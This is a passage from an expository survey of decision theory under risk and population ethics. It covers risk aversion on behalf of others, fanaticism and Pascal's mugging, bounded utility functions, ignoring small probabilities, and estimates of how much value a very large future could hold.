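So far the argument applies only to risk-averse donors. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with an example in which the leader of eight roped climbers must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous section where a fall would badly injure them all. Five would want to go on and three would want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests that people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them, at least when someone could be harmed. Buchak defends a stronger principle, that when we don't know a person's attitude to risk, we should assume the most risk-averse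 one that is reasonable. Since most people are risk-averse, Pettigrew concludes that even a risk-neutral donor might have to use a cautious r for humanity as a whole.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, offer a more natural explanation of why turning back seems right. People may believe that the leader has a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent. Such a duty would also explain why a surgeon seems permitted to perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient, even if the surgeon knows nothing about the patient's attitude to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim only that the duty better explains common intuitions, not that it exists. If they are right, those intuitions give little support to the extra weight Pettigrew gives the cautious.

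Choices that affect who will exist create a further difficulty. In one of their cases, a couple can have a child now or a different child later. The first would be either very happy or very unhappy and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly be satisfied but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child they have, its attitude to risk implies that they chose wrongly, because a cautious attitude favors the safe option and a risk-loving one favors the gamble. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen also objects to using cautious attitudes on behalf of future people, arguing that no known way of combining their interests both respects their attitudes to risk and gives acceptable results when the size of the population varies.

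Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's practical reply is stronger, because it applies even to a very risk-averse agent. Such an agent could work directly against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. If two actions reduce the chance of misery equally, the one that makes happy or middling futures more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever the agent's r. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that humanity could end quietly, because some people would always go on having children. Realistic ways of causing extinction, such as war, would probably also make a miserable future more likely.

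They add a case that counts against Buchak's rule itself. Two planets share a 70 per cent chance of becoming utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30 per cent chance of becoming dystopias, worth −100 each. With r(p) = p², this gamble is worth less than extinction on both planets. Humanity can end itself now, or wait for an even chance of getting the technology to reach the other planet and end civilisation there too. Ending now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5, so the agent prefers to give up a chance of preventing the gamble it considers too risky. Waiting adds a middling outcome, which takes more weight from the utopia than from the dystopia.

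### Risk in one's own contribution

Donors often cite risk aversion when they split their money between charities or avoid projects that will probably achieve nothing. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) point out that this caution concerns the donor's own contribution, meaning how much better the outcome is than if she had done nothing. A donor who funds work against extinction may be making the world safer, even if her own money will almost certainly make no difference. Greaves and colleagues argue that risk aversion about one's own contribution conflicts with benevolence.

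Their argument uses a coin toss, here with specific numbers for the better option.

| | World if heads | World if tails | Difference if heads | Difference if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | – | – |
| Option A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Option A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, and option B an even chance of 10 or 25. B stochastically dominates A, which means it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some levels. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should prefer B. But a donor who takes the square root of her own contribution values A at 3.16 and B at 2.5, so she chooses the option that is worse for the world.

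Aversion to risk about the world's total value doesn't lead to this mistake. Since φ and r are both strictly increasing, an agent that applies either to the total will choose option B. The formula for V can't represent the donor's kind of caution, because it scores an outcome without comparing it with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

Groups of such donors can make things worse for certain. Suppose Rio and Renzo can each fund either a safe project that saves two lives but has a small downside, equal to losing 0.1 of a life, or a risky project that saves either four lives or none. The two risky projects depend on the same event in opposite ways, so exactly one will succeed. Each donor dislikes the risk of achieving nothing and chooses the safe project, for a total benefit of 3.8 lives. If both had taken the risk, they would have saved four. Greaves and colleagues think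 a person may reasonably want to make a difference because she wants her own life to be meaningful, but she should not mistake this for wanting the world to be better.

Agents who care only about the world can still hinder each other if they differ in how cautious they are about its total value. In another of the paper's cases, Liu maximises expected value and Hong is risk-averse. The table shows the value of the world after a fair coin lands heads or tails.

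| | Liu chooses A | Liu chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Hong chooses A | 50 or 150 | 1 or 201 |
| Hong chooses B | 98 either way | 49 or 149 |

Liu does better with B whatever Hong does, because it raises the expected value by 1. If Hong's φ is a square root, B is better for her too, because it always reduces the risk enough to outweigh the loss in expected value. So they both choose B and get 49 or 149, when they could have had 50 or 150 by both choosing A. They agree about the coin and about which outcomes are better, so further information about either would not help them.

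## Small probabilities of vast value

An agent can either bring about 10^10 good lives for certain or take a gamble with one chance in 10^12 of bringing about 10^30 good lives and otherwise none. If each good life is worth 1 unit, the expected value of the certain option is 10^10 and that of the gamble is 10^−12 × 10^30, or 10^18. An agent that maximises the expected sum of welfare therefore gambles, although it will almost certainly bring about no good lives.

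If a value function has no upper limit, then for any certain value v and any probability p above zero, there is a possible prize worth more than v/p, and a gamble with probability p of winning it has a higher expected value than v. This implies that any certain good, however large, is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good, a view philosophers call fanaticism.

The cautious rules for risk only raise the prize the agent demands. With Buchak's rule and r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 10^−24 × 10^30, or 10^6, so the agent refuses it. It would accept the gamble for a prize of 10^35. If φ is a square root, a prize of 10^36 is enough. Fanaticism doesn't depend on the total view either. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, points out that one sufficiently long and blissful life could raise a population's average welfare to any level, so the average view combined with expected value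 is also fanatical.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the best-known example in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and admitted that he had no satisfactory answer to it. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay ten times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses because he sees only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his word. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers to extend Pascal's life by any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at 1 in 10^16, and he values his wallet at one happy day. When the mugger offers 10^18 extra days, the expected gain is 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

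Pascal had a good reply earlier in the conversation, when the mugger raised his offer to 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. He said that such a large repayment was much less likely. If his probability always fell faster than the promise grew, no promise could tempt him. For example, if the chance of receiving n days were 1 in n², the expected gain would be only 1/n days.

Several readers of Paul Christiano's post *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) discuss a "leverage penalty" of this kind, which would make it very unlikely in advance that one person's decision affects a vast number of others. One commenter accepts that such influence is improbable, but sees no reason to apply the penalty to the size of the universe. If a universe can contain an enormous number of people whose fates depend on one decision, it can also contain an enormous number who make ordinary decisions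 much like one's own.

A penalty also helps less when the wager involves no magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger argues from plausible claims about how long humanity might last and from the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday action will affect its future. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility, and the two discuss how far this would protect him from future muggers.

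### The St Petersburg game

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units of value if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite. An agent with an unbounded utility function would give up any finite value to play, although its chance of winning more than 1,000 units is only 1 in 512.

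The game is therefore better than every prize it can give. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine two independent games that are equally good beforehand. Whatever the agent wins in one, they would exchange it for a chance to play the other. Beckstead and Thomas prove that this problem affects every fanatical view, including those that reject expected value. On a fanatical view, for any certain prize, even a small chance of some larger prize is better. A game can therefore be better than all of its own results if its prizes grow quickly enough.

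Christiano's proof is even simpler. It starts with a game that has a ½ chance of nothing, a ¼ chance of 1 unit, a ⅛ chance of 3, a 1/16 chance of 9, and so on, with each prize three times the last. It then replaces every result with an even chance of nothing or the next prize up. Each replacement is an improvement, since an even chance of 3 is better than 1, and an even chance of 9 is better than 3. But the resulting game has the same prizes with the same probabilities as the original, so the game would have to be better than itself.

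If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a game can seem better or worse than nothing depending on how we group its prizes. Suppose the prizes are 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on. If we group the first prize with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every group has a negative expected value, so the game seems worse than nothing. But the game seems better than nothing if we leave the first prize on its own and group the second with the third and so on, because every group then has a positive expected value.

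Christiano's argument assumes that an agent can improve a game by improving each of its infinitely many parts. One could reject that assumption, or refuse to consider games with infinitely many possible results. But Christiano points out that an agent that thinks arbitrarily large values are possible should presumably give some probability to facing such a game, and then all its options might have infinite expected value. He thinks the easiest solution is to give up unbounded utilities, though he adds that people can't simply decide what they care about.

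### A chain of small trades

Rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas describe a dying person who receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for 10 years that works with a probability of 0.999, then to exchange that for a ticket for 100 years that works with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and reduces its probability by only a tenth of a per cent, so each seems well worth making. The person dies that night after making 50,000 exchanges, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

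There are three ways to respond:

- **Recklessness** accepts that the last ticket is better than the first. This is fanaticism under another name.
- **Timidity** holds that at some point in such a series, a tiny reduction in probability matters so much that no larger prize can make up for it.
- **Intransitivity** holds that each ticket can be better than the one before it without the last being better than the first.

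The argument applies to any kind of good. If timidity is false, a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight reduction in its probability. A finite number of slight reductions leads from certainty to any probability above zero. With reductions of 1 per cent, it takes 2,750 steps to reach the probability of 10^−12 in the opening wager. If "better than" is transitive, some gamble with that probability must then be better than 10^10 lives for certain.

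The sequences that lead from death to mild headaches, or from excellent lives to poor ones, have a similar structure, but in those one can look for a step at which the kind of harm or the quality of life changes. Beckstead and Thomas think their sequence is harder to break, because there is no natural boundary between high and low probabilities. An agent that averages numbers can't have intransitive preferences, so it is reckless if the numbers have no upper limit and timid if they do.

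### What a bounded function costs

A bounded value function has a limit that no outcome can exceed. For example, let φ(x) = x/(x + K) with K = 10^12. This function gives a world with 10^12 good lives a value of 0.5 and approaches 1 as the number of lives grows. The certain 10^10 lives in the opening wager are worth about 0.0099. The gamble is worth less than 10^−12, because its prize can't be worth more than 1. The agent therefore refuses the gamble, however large the prize.

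The same agent is also extremely cautious when the odds are good. It prefers a certain 10^14 lives, which it values at 0.9901, to a 99 per cent chance of 10^30 lives, which it values at 0.99, although 10^30 is 10^16 times as many. With K = 10^18, the agent refuses the opening wager and takes the 99 per cent chance, as most people probably would. But whatever K is, the agent prefers a certain 100 × K lives (here 10^20) to a 99 per cent chance of any larger number. No fact about the lives themselves determines K, which also affects how easily a future can come close to the best possible.

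A limit on how bad things can get is harder to accept than a limit on how good they can get. If the agent limits the badness of misery in the same way as the goodness of happiness, it prefers a 99 per cent chance of 10^30 miserable lives to a certainty of 10^14 miserable lives. Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical that extra years of happy life have only limited value for a person, but they grant that this might be so. They see no sign that further years of a bad life become less bad.

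They also argue that every timid view makes choices depend strangely on distant places. Suppose a galaxy beyond anyone's influence has a 99 per cent chance of containing 10^14 good lives, and otherwise contains none. An agent with K = 10^12 can add lives to its own galaxy in one of two ways, both of which depend on the same unknown fact.

| | 99% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy | 10^14 | 0 |
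| Option A adds | 0 | 10^14 |
| Option B adds | 10^30 | 0 |
| Total with A | 10^14 | 10^14 |
| Total with B | 10^30 + 10^14 | 0 |

The totals are the same as in the previous choice, so the agent chooses A. It prefers a 1 per cent chance of creating 10^14 lives to a 99 per cent chance of creating 10^30, because of lives that it can't affect.

Another of their arguments against timidity starts with a raffle that has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. The organisers change it so that a win usually saves 10,000 lives, but in 1 per cent of wins saves only 999. This seems a clear improvement. They repeat the change, each time multiplying the usual prize by ten and saving one fewer life in the rare bad result. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid agent must at some point reject such a change, even though the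 gain is 99 times as likely as the loss of a single life.

An agent with a bounded utility function may still pursue remote possibilities. In one example, a utopia's records describe a long and happy past worth 10^18 units, but there is a one in a million chance that the records are false and the past contained almost nothing of value. If the records are true and K = 10^12, the world is already so close to the function's limit that further benefits hardly count. An act that helps one person only if the records are false is therefore worth about as much to the agent as an act that helps a million people only if they are true.

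Defenders of a bounded function can reply that intuitions about these cases are unreliable because they involve numbers like 10^30 lives. The same reply also weakens the intuition against fanaticism. The reply is weaker against the raffle, since the judgement that 10,000 lives are worth a small risk of saving 999 rather than 1,000 doesn't depend on such large numbers.

### Ignoring small probabilities

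Another way to avoid fanaticism is to leave value unbounded but ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Bradley Monton has defended a version he calls Nicolausian discounting. Monton argues that the long-run defence of expected value fails here, because nobody lives long enough to take a gamble with one chance in 10^12 often enough to make a win likely. Wilkinson finds this reasonable when people are choosing for themselves, but replies that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of many agents, and if enough of them take such gambles, some will win. That reply requires roughly 10^12 independent gambles.

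The simplest version of the rule depends on how the outcomes are described. A probability of one half of gaining ten more years of happy life is well above any threshold. But those ten years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and an agent that ignored them all would see no value in the offer. Beckstead and Thomas therefore suggest ordering the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties.

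This version still behaves oddly near the threshold. If the threshold is one in a billion, the agent prefers a chance slightly above that of creating one life to a chance slightly below it of creating 10^80 lives. It would also still give up any certain good for a just over one-in-a-billion chance of a large enough prize, which looks almost as fanatical.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below one in a million and faces 10,000 independent risks of catastrophe, each with a probability of one in ten million. If it considers them separately, it will do nothing to remove any of them. If it considers them together, it faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, which is well above its threshold. The agent therefore needs a rule for grouping its decisions as well as a threshold.

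The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that any practical rule for making decisions must tolerate small errors, so if agents may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, they may also ignore those with a probability close enough to zero. Wilkinson answers that the same tolerance would then apply to the new threshold. If agents may ignore probabilities below ε, they may also ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all probabilities. Smith's point does explain why people with limited time simplify their calculations by neglecting remote possibilities, but it doesn't show that the neglected outcomes don't matter.

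### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson defends fanaticism without assuming that expected value is the right rule. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research into how minds might run on positronium, an exotic form of matter, in the distant future. The research has a minute chance, perhaps 1 in 10^100, of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson admits that he too finds funding the research counterintuitive, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In experiments he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and some would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss.

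These findings show that people often give small probabilities too little weight. They don't establish that a probability of 1 in 10^100 should get its full weight, so Wilkinson also argues from principles. One principle is that multiplying all the values in a choice by the same number shouldn't change which option is better. The agent with K = 10^12 breaks this rule. It prefers a 99 per cent chance of 10^26 lives to a certain 10^10, but when both numbers of lives are 10,000 times as large, it chooses the certain option. An opponent of fanaticism can keep the rule only by accepting a sharp threshold, at which an arbitrarily small change in probability matters more than any difference in value.

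His main argument relies on stochastic dominance. Neither option in the opening wager dominates the other, since the certain option is more likely to reach 10^10 and the gamble is more likely to reach 10^20. But the value of the world also includes everything the choice doesn't affect. Suppose the agent is very uncertain about this background value, and consider the chance that the total reaches some target. The certain 10^10 makes a difference only if the background falls short of the target by at most 10^10, while the gamble makes a difference if it pays off and the shortfall is at most 10^30. If the background could lie anywhere in a wide enough range, the gamble is more likely to make a difference whatever the target is, so it dominates.

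Wilkinson takes this result from Tarsney. It holds when the uncertainty about the background follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and the spread (the distance from the centre within which half of the probability lies) is at least v/p. In the opening wager, v/p is 10^10/10^−12, or 10^22. If the target is the centre of the distribution, the certain option has about 3.2 chances in 10^13 of making a difference, and the gamble has 5 in 10^13.

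Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance but rejects fanaticism must therefore let uncertainty about remote events affect the choice. Wilkinson compares this to the Egyptology objection, that the average view makes choices depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. For those who reject fanaticism, even being unsure how happy they were can change the choice.

The Indology objection goes further. Suppose the agent is uncertain about the value of life in the Indus Valley Civilisation, which archaeologists understand less well than ancient Egypt. Years of research could reveal the exact value. Whatever that value was, the agent would then judge the gamble no better than the certain option, since adding the same known amount to both should make no difference. The agent already knows it would judge this way, but it must prefer the gamble until it does the research.

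An agent with a bounded φ avoids the Indology objection because it holds that adding a known amount to both options can change which is better. For such an agent, adding b lives elsewhere has exactly the same effect as raising K by b. If it knew that more than about 10^22 good lives existed in other galaxies, it would take the opening gamble. The agent could in principle discover how many people live in those galaxies, but it is strange for this choice to depend on that number.

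### Russell's replies

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the general principles behind these arguments count against fanaticism. He takes the Indology objection to rely on a reflection principle, which says that if one option would be no better than another whatever the agent learned, it is no better now. Suppose an agent can play either of two independent games like the St Petersburg game, and Y's prizes are slightly larger than X's. By stochastic dominance, Y is better than X. But once the agent learns what Y pays, Y is worth only that finite amount, and the unplayed X is better. This holds whatever Y pays, so by reflection Y is no better than X now. Fanaticism is what allows a game to be better than all of its own prizes, so anyone who accepts both stochastic dominance and reflection has to reject it.

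Russell finds a similar conflict in Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant galaxies. That argument draws support from separability, the principle that what happens far away doesn't affect which local option is better. Russell uses three lotteries whose prizes are happy lives, all decided by the same coin tosses. W is the ordinary St Petersburg game. X and Y also depend on an extra coin, as the table shows for the first three possible lengths of the game.

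| | Extra coin heads | Extra coin tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 4, 8 |
| X | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 7, 15 |
| Y | 3, 7, 15 | 1, 1, 1 |
| X and Y together | 4, 8, 16 | 4, 8, 16 |
| Two copies of W | 4, 8, 16 | 4, 8, 16 |

X has a ½ chance of 1 life, a ¼ chance of 3 and a ⅛ chance of 7, which is one life fewer than W at each probability. W is therefore better than X by stochastic dominance, and better than Y for the same reason. By separability, having W in both galaxies should be better than having X in one and Y in the other. But the two arrangements produce the same number of lives however the coins land. If only the number of lives matters, separability and stochastic dominance can't both be true.

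Both arguments can survive in a weaker form. If separability applies only to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, it is compatible with stochastic dominance and still leads to fanaticism. Russell doubts that this restriction has any independent justification, because the reason for ignoring distant galaxies seems just as good when the number of outcomes is infinite. One defence of the restriction is that many rules that hold for finite sums fail for infinite ones. For example, rearranging an infinite sum can change its value, but this is no reason to distrust ordinary addition. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, argues that the premises of the Egyptology argument are justified despite objections from Russell and the philosopher Zachary Goodsell.

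Russell's results weaken one of the main reasons for accepting fanaticism, which was that it fitted into a simple theory with general principles. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. A bounded utility function can satisfy both stochastic dominance and reflection, and some versions also satisfy separability. But those versions need a separate limit for each region, so once one galaxy is close to its limit, no improvement there can make up for a large loss in another.

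### Requiring only stochastic dominance

Tarsney avoids the choice between recklessness and timidity by treating stochastic dominance as the only requirement on choices under risk. When neither option dominates, neither is better and the agent may choose either. An agent with no uncertainty about the rest of the world may therefore accept or refuse the opening gamble, but if its uncertainty is wide enough, the gamble dominates and the agent must take it.

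According to Wilkinson, Tarsney thinks people's actual uncertainty is wide enough to settle many such choices. The value of distant events probably depends on how many planets are inhabited, which could be almost any number. Tarsney argues that this uncertainty makes many gambles with a probability of at least one in a billion better than their safe alternatives, and probably some with much lower odds. His approach would then require some gambles that look fanatical and leave others optional.

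Under this theory, an agent that had to take a gamble could become free to refuse it if astronomers narrowed the range of possible values for the rest of the universe, even if the gamble's odds and prize stayed the same. The theory also permits some choices that seem clearly wrong, such as choosing 10^14 lives for certain over a 99.9999 per cent chance of 10^30 when there is no background uncertainty. Russell calls its rejection of fanaticism half-hearted, because it never ranks the fanatical gamble as worse. An agent that gives every prospect a single number can't follow the theory.

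### How evidence affects a wager

The next table compares the rules in two choices. In each, an agent that knows the exact probabilities must choose between a guaranteed number of lives and a chance of 10^30 lives.

| Rule | Certain 10^10 or a 10^−12 chance | Certain 10^14 or a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Gamble | Gamble |
| Bounded, K = 10^12 | Certain | Certain |
| Bounded, K = 10^18 | Certain | Gamble |
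| Bounded, K = 10^24 | Gamble | Gamble |
| Ignore probabilities below 10^−9 | Certain | Gamble |
| Ignore probabilities below 10^−15 | Gamble | Gamble |
| Dominance only, no background uncertainty | Either | Either |
| Dominance only, background spread of 10^22 | Gamble | Gamble |

Evidence about the odds can reduce the disagreement between the agents. If they learned that the chance of winning the first gamble was 10^−25, its expected value would fall to 10^5, and even the agent that maximises expected value would choose the certain 10^10. But that agent would gamble again if the prize were 10^40. The agents with bounded functions would still refuse, as would those that ignore probabilities below 10^−9 or 10^−15. K and the threshold are value parameters, so evidence about the odds does not change them.

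A fanatical agent may keep pursuing a prize that might be infinite, however unlikely success becomes. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a chance of an infinite good is at least as good as the same chance of any finite good. A fanatical agent prefers a tiny chance of some finite good to any certain finite good, so it must also prefer the same tiny chance of an infinite good. They imagine distant descendants of humanity who can use their resources to build a utopia or to search for a way to create infinite value. The search will never succeed, because infinite value is impossible, but the descendants can't be certain of that.

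Suppose the agents start with a 1 per cent probability that infinite value is possible, and that if it is possible, each research project has an even chance of success. Every failure roughly halves the probability that infinite value is possible. An agent that ignores possibilities less likely than one in a million stops searching after 14 failures, and one with a threshold of one in 10^12 stops after 34. A fanatical agent would draw the same conclusions from the failures as the other two, but it would begin a thirty-fifth project instead of building the utopia.

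## How much value a wrong rule loses in a very large future

The prize of 10^30 lives in those wagers is close to a serious estimate of the number of future people. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) multiplied the number of people each region of space could support in a century by the number of centuries people might live there. After allowing for the chance that humanity never leaves Earth, Newberry expects around 10^30 future lives, compared with the roughly 10^11 people who have lived so far.

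| Where people live | Lives per century | Centuries | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^10 | 10^4 | 10^14 |
| Solar System | 10^19 | 10^8 | 10^27 |
| Milky Way | 10^25 | 10^11 | 10^36 |
| Affectable universe | 10^35 | 10^10 | 10^45 |
| Affectable universe, digital people | 10^44 | 10^10 | 10^54 |

The Earth figure assumes about 11 billion people at a time for a million years, which is at the low end of how long mammal species last. The Sun gives out about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so Newberry assumes the Solar System could support two billion times as many people. Digital people would be minds running on computers, each using about as much power as a human brain. The affectable universe is everything a civilisation starting from Earth could ever influence, and it contains about 20 billion galaxies and 10^22 stars. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021)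 treats it as one of the basic limits physics sets on such a civilisation.

Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) had already made the loss from delaying such a future a topic in philosophy. By 2014 he estimated that at least 10^35 human lives were physically possible, or 10^58 with digital people. Newberry points out that these are numbers of possible people, not expected people. But even small probabilities can make the expected number very large. Newberry imagines a sceptic who gives humanity one chance in 10,000 of settling the Solar System and none of going further. Newberry's model gives this sceptic 10^28 expected lives, but the listed inputs multiply to only about 10^23, which is still a trillion times as many people as have ever lived.

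### Why size makes disagreements matter

Rules that agree about ordinary choices can disagree about how to use a galaxy's resources. Suppose one agent has a critical level of 0 and another has a critical level of 10. Both would cure a patient's back pain, because the cure doesn't change who exists. Now suppose both can also settle space, where each unit of resources can support any one of three populations.

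| Population | Value if c = 0 | Value if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people at 5 | 500 | −500 |
| 20 people at 20 | 400 | 200 |
| 4 people at 70 | 280 | 240 |

The first agent creates 100 people at 5 everywhere, and the second creates 4 people at 70. If the correct critical level is 0, the second agent's mistake loses 44 per cent of the achievable value. If the correct level is 10, the first agent's future is worse than an empty universe. The middle population would yield at least 80 per cent of the achievable value on either view, but neither agent has a reason to accept less than its own maximum.

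These percentages are the same for one planet or 20 billion galaxies, but the larger future has far more lives at stake. The mistake could also be hard to reverse. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in *Better Futures*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the first wave of settlement may capture almost all the resources that will ever be available, because a star system may be easier to defend than to attack. If AI greatly speeds up industrial growth, this wave could begin within decades. Letting the first arrivals keep what they claim might leave most of space to a few people, and dividing it equally might give much of it to people who waste it.

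### Measuring a future against the best feasible one

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future against the best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. This future scores 1 and extinction scores 0. Any other future scores p if having it for certain is as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and probability 1 − p of extinction. They call a future mostly great if it scores at least 0.5.

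The score depends on the agent's attitude to risk as well as on how much welfare the future contains. On the total view, a future with half the welfare of the best feasible one scores 0.5 with no risk aversion and 0.71 if φ is a square root.

MacAskill uses such scores to compare two ways of improving the future. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10 per cent of the best feasible value. Removing the risk of extinction would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of that value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. MacAskill grants that the second task is probably much harder.

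In the "common-sense utopia" used to test the argument, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy and free to live as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that, on most plausible moral views, even this future probably falls far short of a mostly great one.

### Multiplying the factors

One of their reasons is that the value of a future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A very low score on one factor then makes the whole product low. For example, the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

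In their simple model, the value of the future is the product of N factors, each independently and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The expected value is therefore (1/2)^N. With five factors, it is about 0.03, although the average factor is still 0.5. The best feasible value, taken as the 99.99th percentile, is about 0.64, so the expected value is about 5 per cent of the best feasible value.

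The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the five factors are independent and that the value of the future is their product. If all five always had the same value, the expected product would be 1/6 instead of 1/32. If the value of the future were the average of the factors, most futures would be mostly great.

| How the five factors combine | Expected share of best feasible value | Chance of a mostly great future |
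|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 5% | 0.6% |
| Multiplied, always equal | 17% | 13% |
| Averaged, independent | 55% | 62% |

The factors seem unlikely to be independent. A society that reasons carefully about freedom will probably also reason carefully about happiness, which would make the factors rise and fall together. But some factors may conflict. A society that greatly values autonomy might let people cause more suffering, which would lower the expected product.

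Whether the factors should be multiplied is partly a moral question. The total view multiplies the number of lives by their average welfare. Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare the future to a person who has everything but lives with chronic pain, and whose life may be closer to an ordinary one than to the best. That comparison makes it plausible that goods interact within a life, but it gives less support to the idea that a flaw in one part of a civilisation cancels what is good elsewhere.

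In this model, the value lost to one mistake also depends on the other factors. If four factors are at 0.9, lowering the fifth from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces the value of the future by 0.52. If the other four are at 0.5, the same change reduces it by only 0.05. A wrong weight on animals or a wrong critical level would therefore do the most damage in a future that was otherwise excellent.

### A million years at 2 per cent

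Suppose an agent in 2100 discounts welfare at 2 per cent a year, although the correct rate is zero, and civilisation will last another million years. The years after 2250 make up more than 99.9 per cent of that time, but the agent gives them less than 5 per cent of the total weight.

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine an option that makes the next year better by some amount and every year from 2250 worse by half that amount. The discounting agent would narrowly refuse it, although they write that it would accept, because the discounted losses come to about 1.2 times the gain. The agent would accept if each loss were a third of the gain, since the discounted losses would then be about 0.8 times the gain. It would then give up about 333,000 units of welfare later for 1 extra unit next year.

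A series of such choices could destroy much of the future's value. Suppose each year would otherwise contain 100 units, and the agent has 150 of these options. It accepts them all, gaining 150 units next year and halving the value of every year from 2250. Even an agent with a discount rate of 0.1 per cent would give up 0.001 units in each year from 2250, or about 1,000 units in total, to gain 1 unit next year.

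Options like these may exist. A civilisation might be able to do much more computing with the same energy if it waited until the universe was colder. An impatient agent would use the energy now. Critics dispute the physics of this proposal, but the same problem arises with any resource that would be worth more later.

### Views that make a great future hard to reach

In their other main argument in *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill go through the possible shapes of a value function. They call a moral view fussy if it counts very few likely futures as mostly great, and easygoing if it counts many. They judge which futures are likely by assuming that nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about whatever is best.

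On an unbounded view such as the total view, achievable value is roughly proportional to the resources available. An ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Even a civilisation that used every galaxy would achieve only a tenth of the best feasible value if it used resources in a typical good way and the best way created ten times as much value.

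Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources are probably far better than most others. They cite a survey in which over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Such reports are weak evidence about how much value future minds could get from a given amount of energy. Still, if value depends on many features of a mind, a typical design is unlikely to come close to the best.

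Since the universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe, a limit on its total value makes little difference to what humanity should do. Take the bounded function x/(x + K) again, with K at 1 per cent of the value humanity could create. If nothing else exists, a civilisation that uses half its resources well gets 99 per cent of the best possible score, so the limit makes a near-best future easier to reach. But if the rest of the universe contains a thousand times as much value as humanity could add, using half the resources well gets only about 50 per cent of the possible increase in score, because the curve is almost straight over such a small range.

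The limit could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. This view ignores distant civilisations, but it can violate stochastic dominance, as the donor's caution about her own contribution did. Its implications also depend on when it applies the limit.

One version of a bounded utility function caps the total value of good things and the total disvalue of bad things separately, then subtracts the second from the first. Suppose each cap is 1, a utopia around a single star scores 0.9, and equally intense misery around a single star scores −0.9. A civilisation that flourishes around 10^22 stars but has misery around one of them scores about 1 − 0.9, or 0.1. The single utopia would be nine times as good. On this view, a mostly great future needs to be almost entirely free of suffering.

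The other version subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, so misery around one star in 10^22 hardly matters. This is the only easygoing view that Moorhouse and MacAskill find, and they think it has serious problems. For example, if a million galaxies of misery are exactly balanced by galaxies of happiness, the score is 0, and adding a utopia around one star raises it to 0.9.

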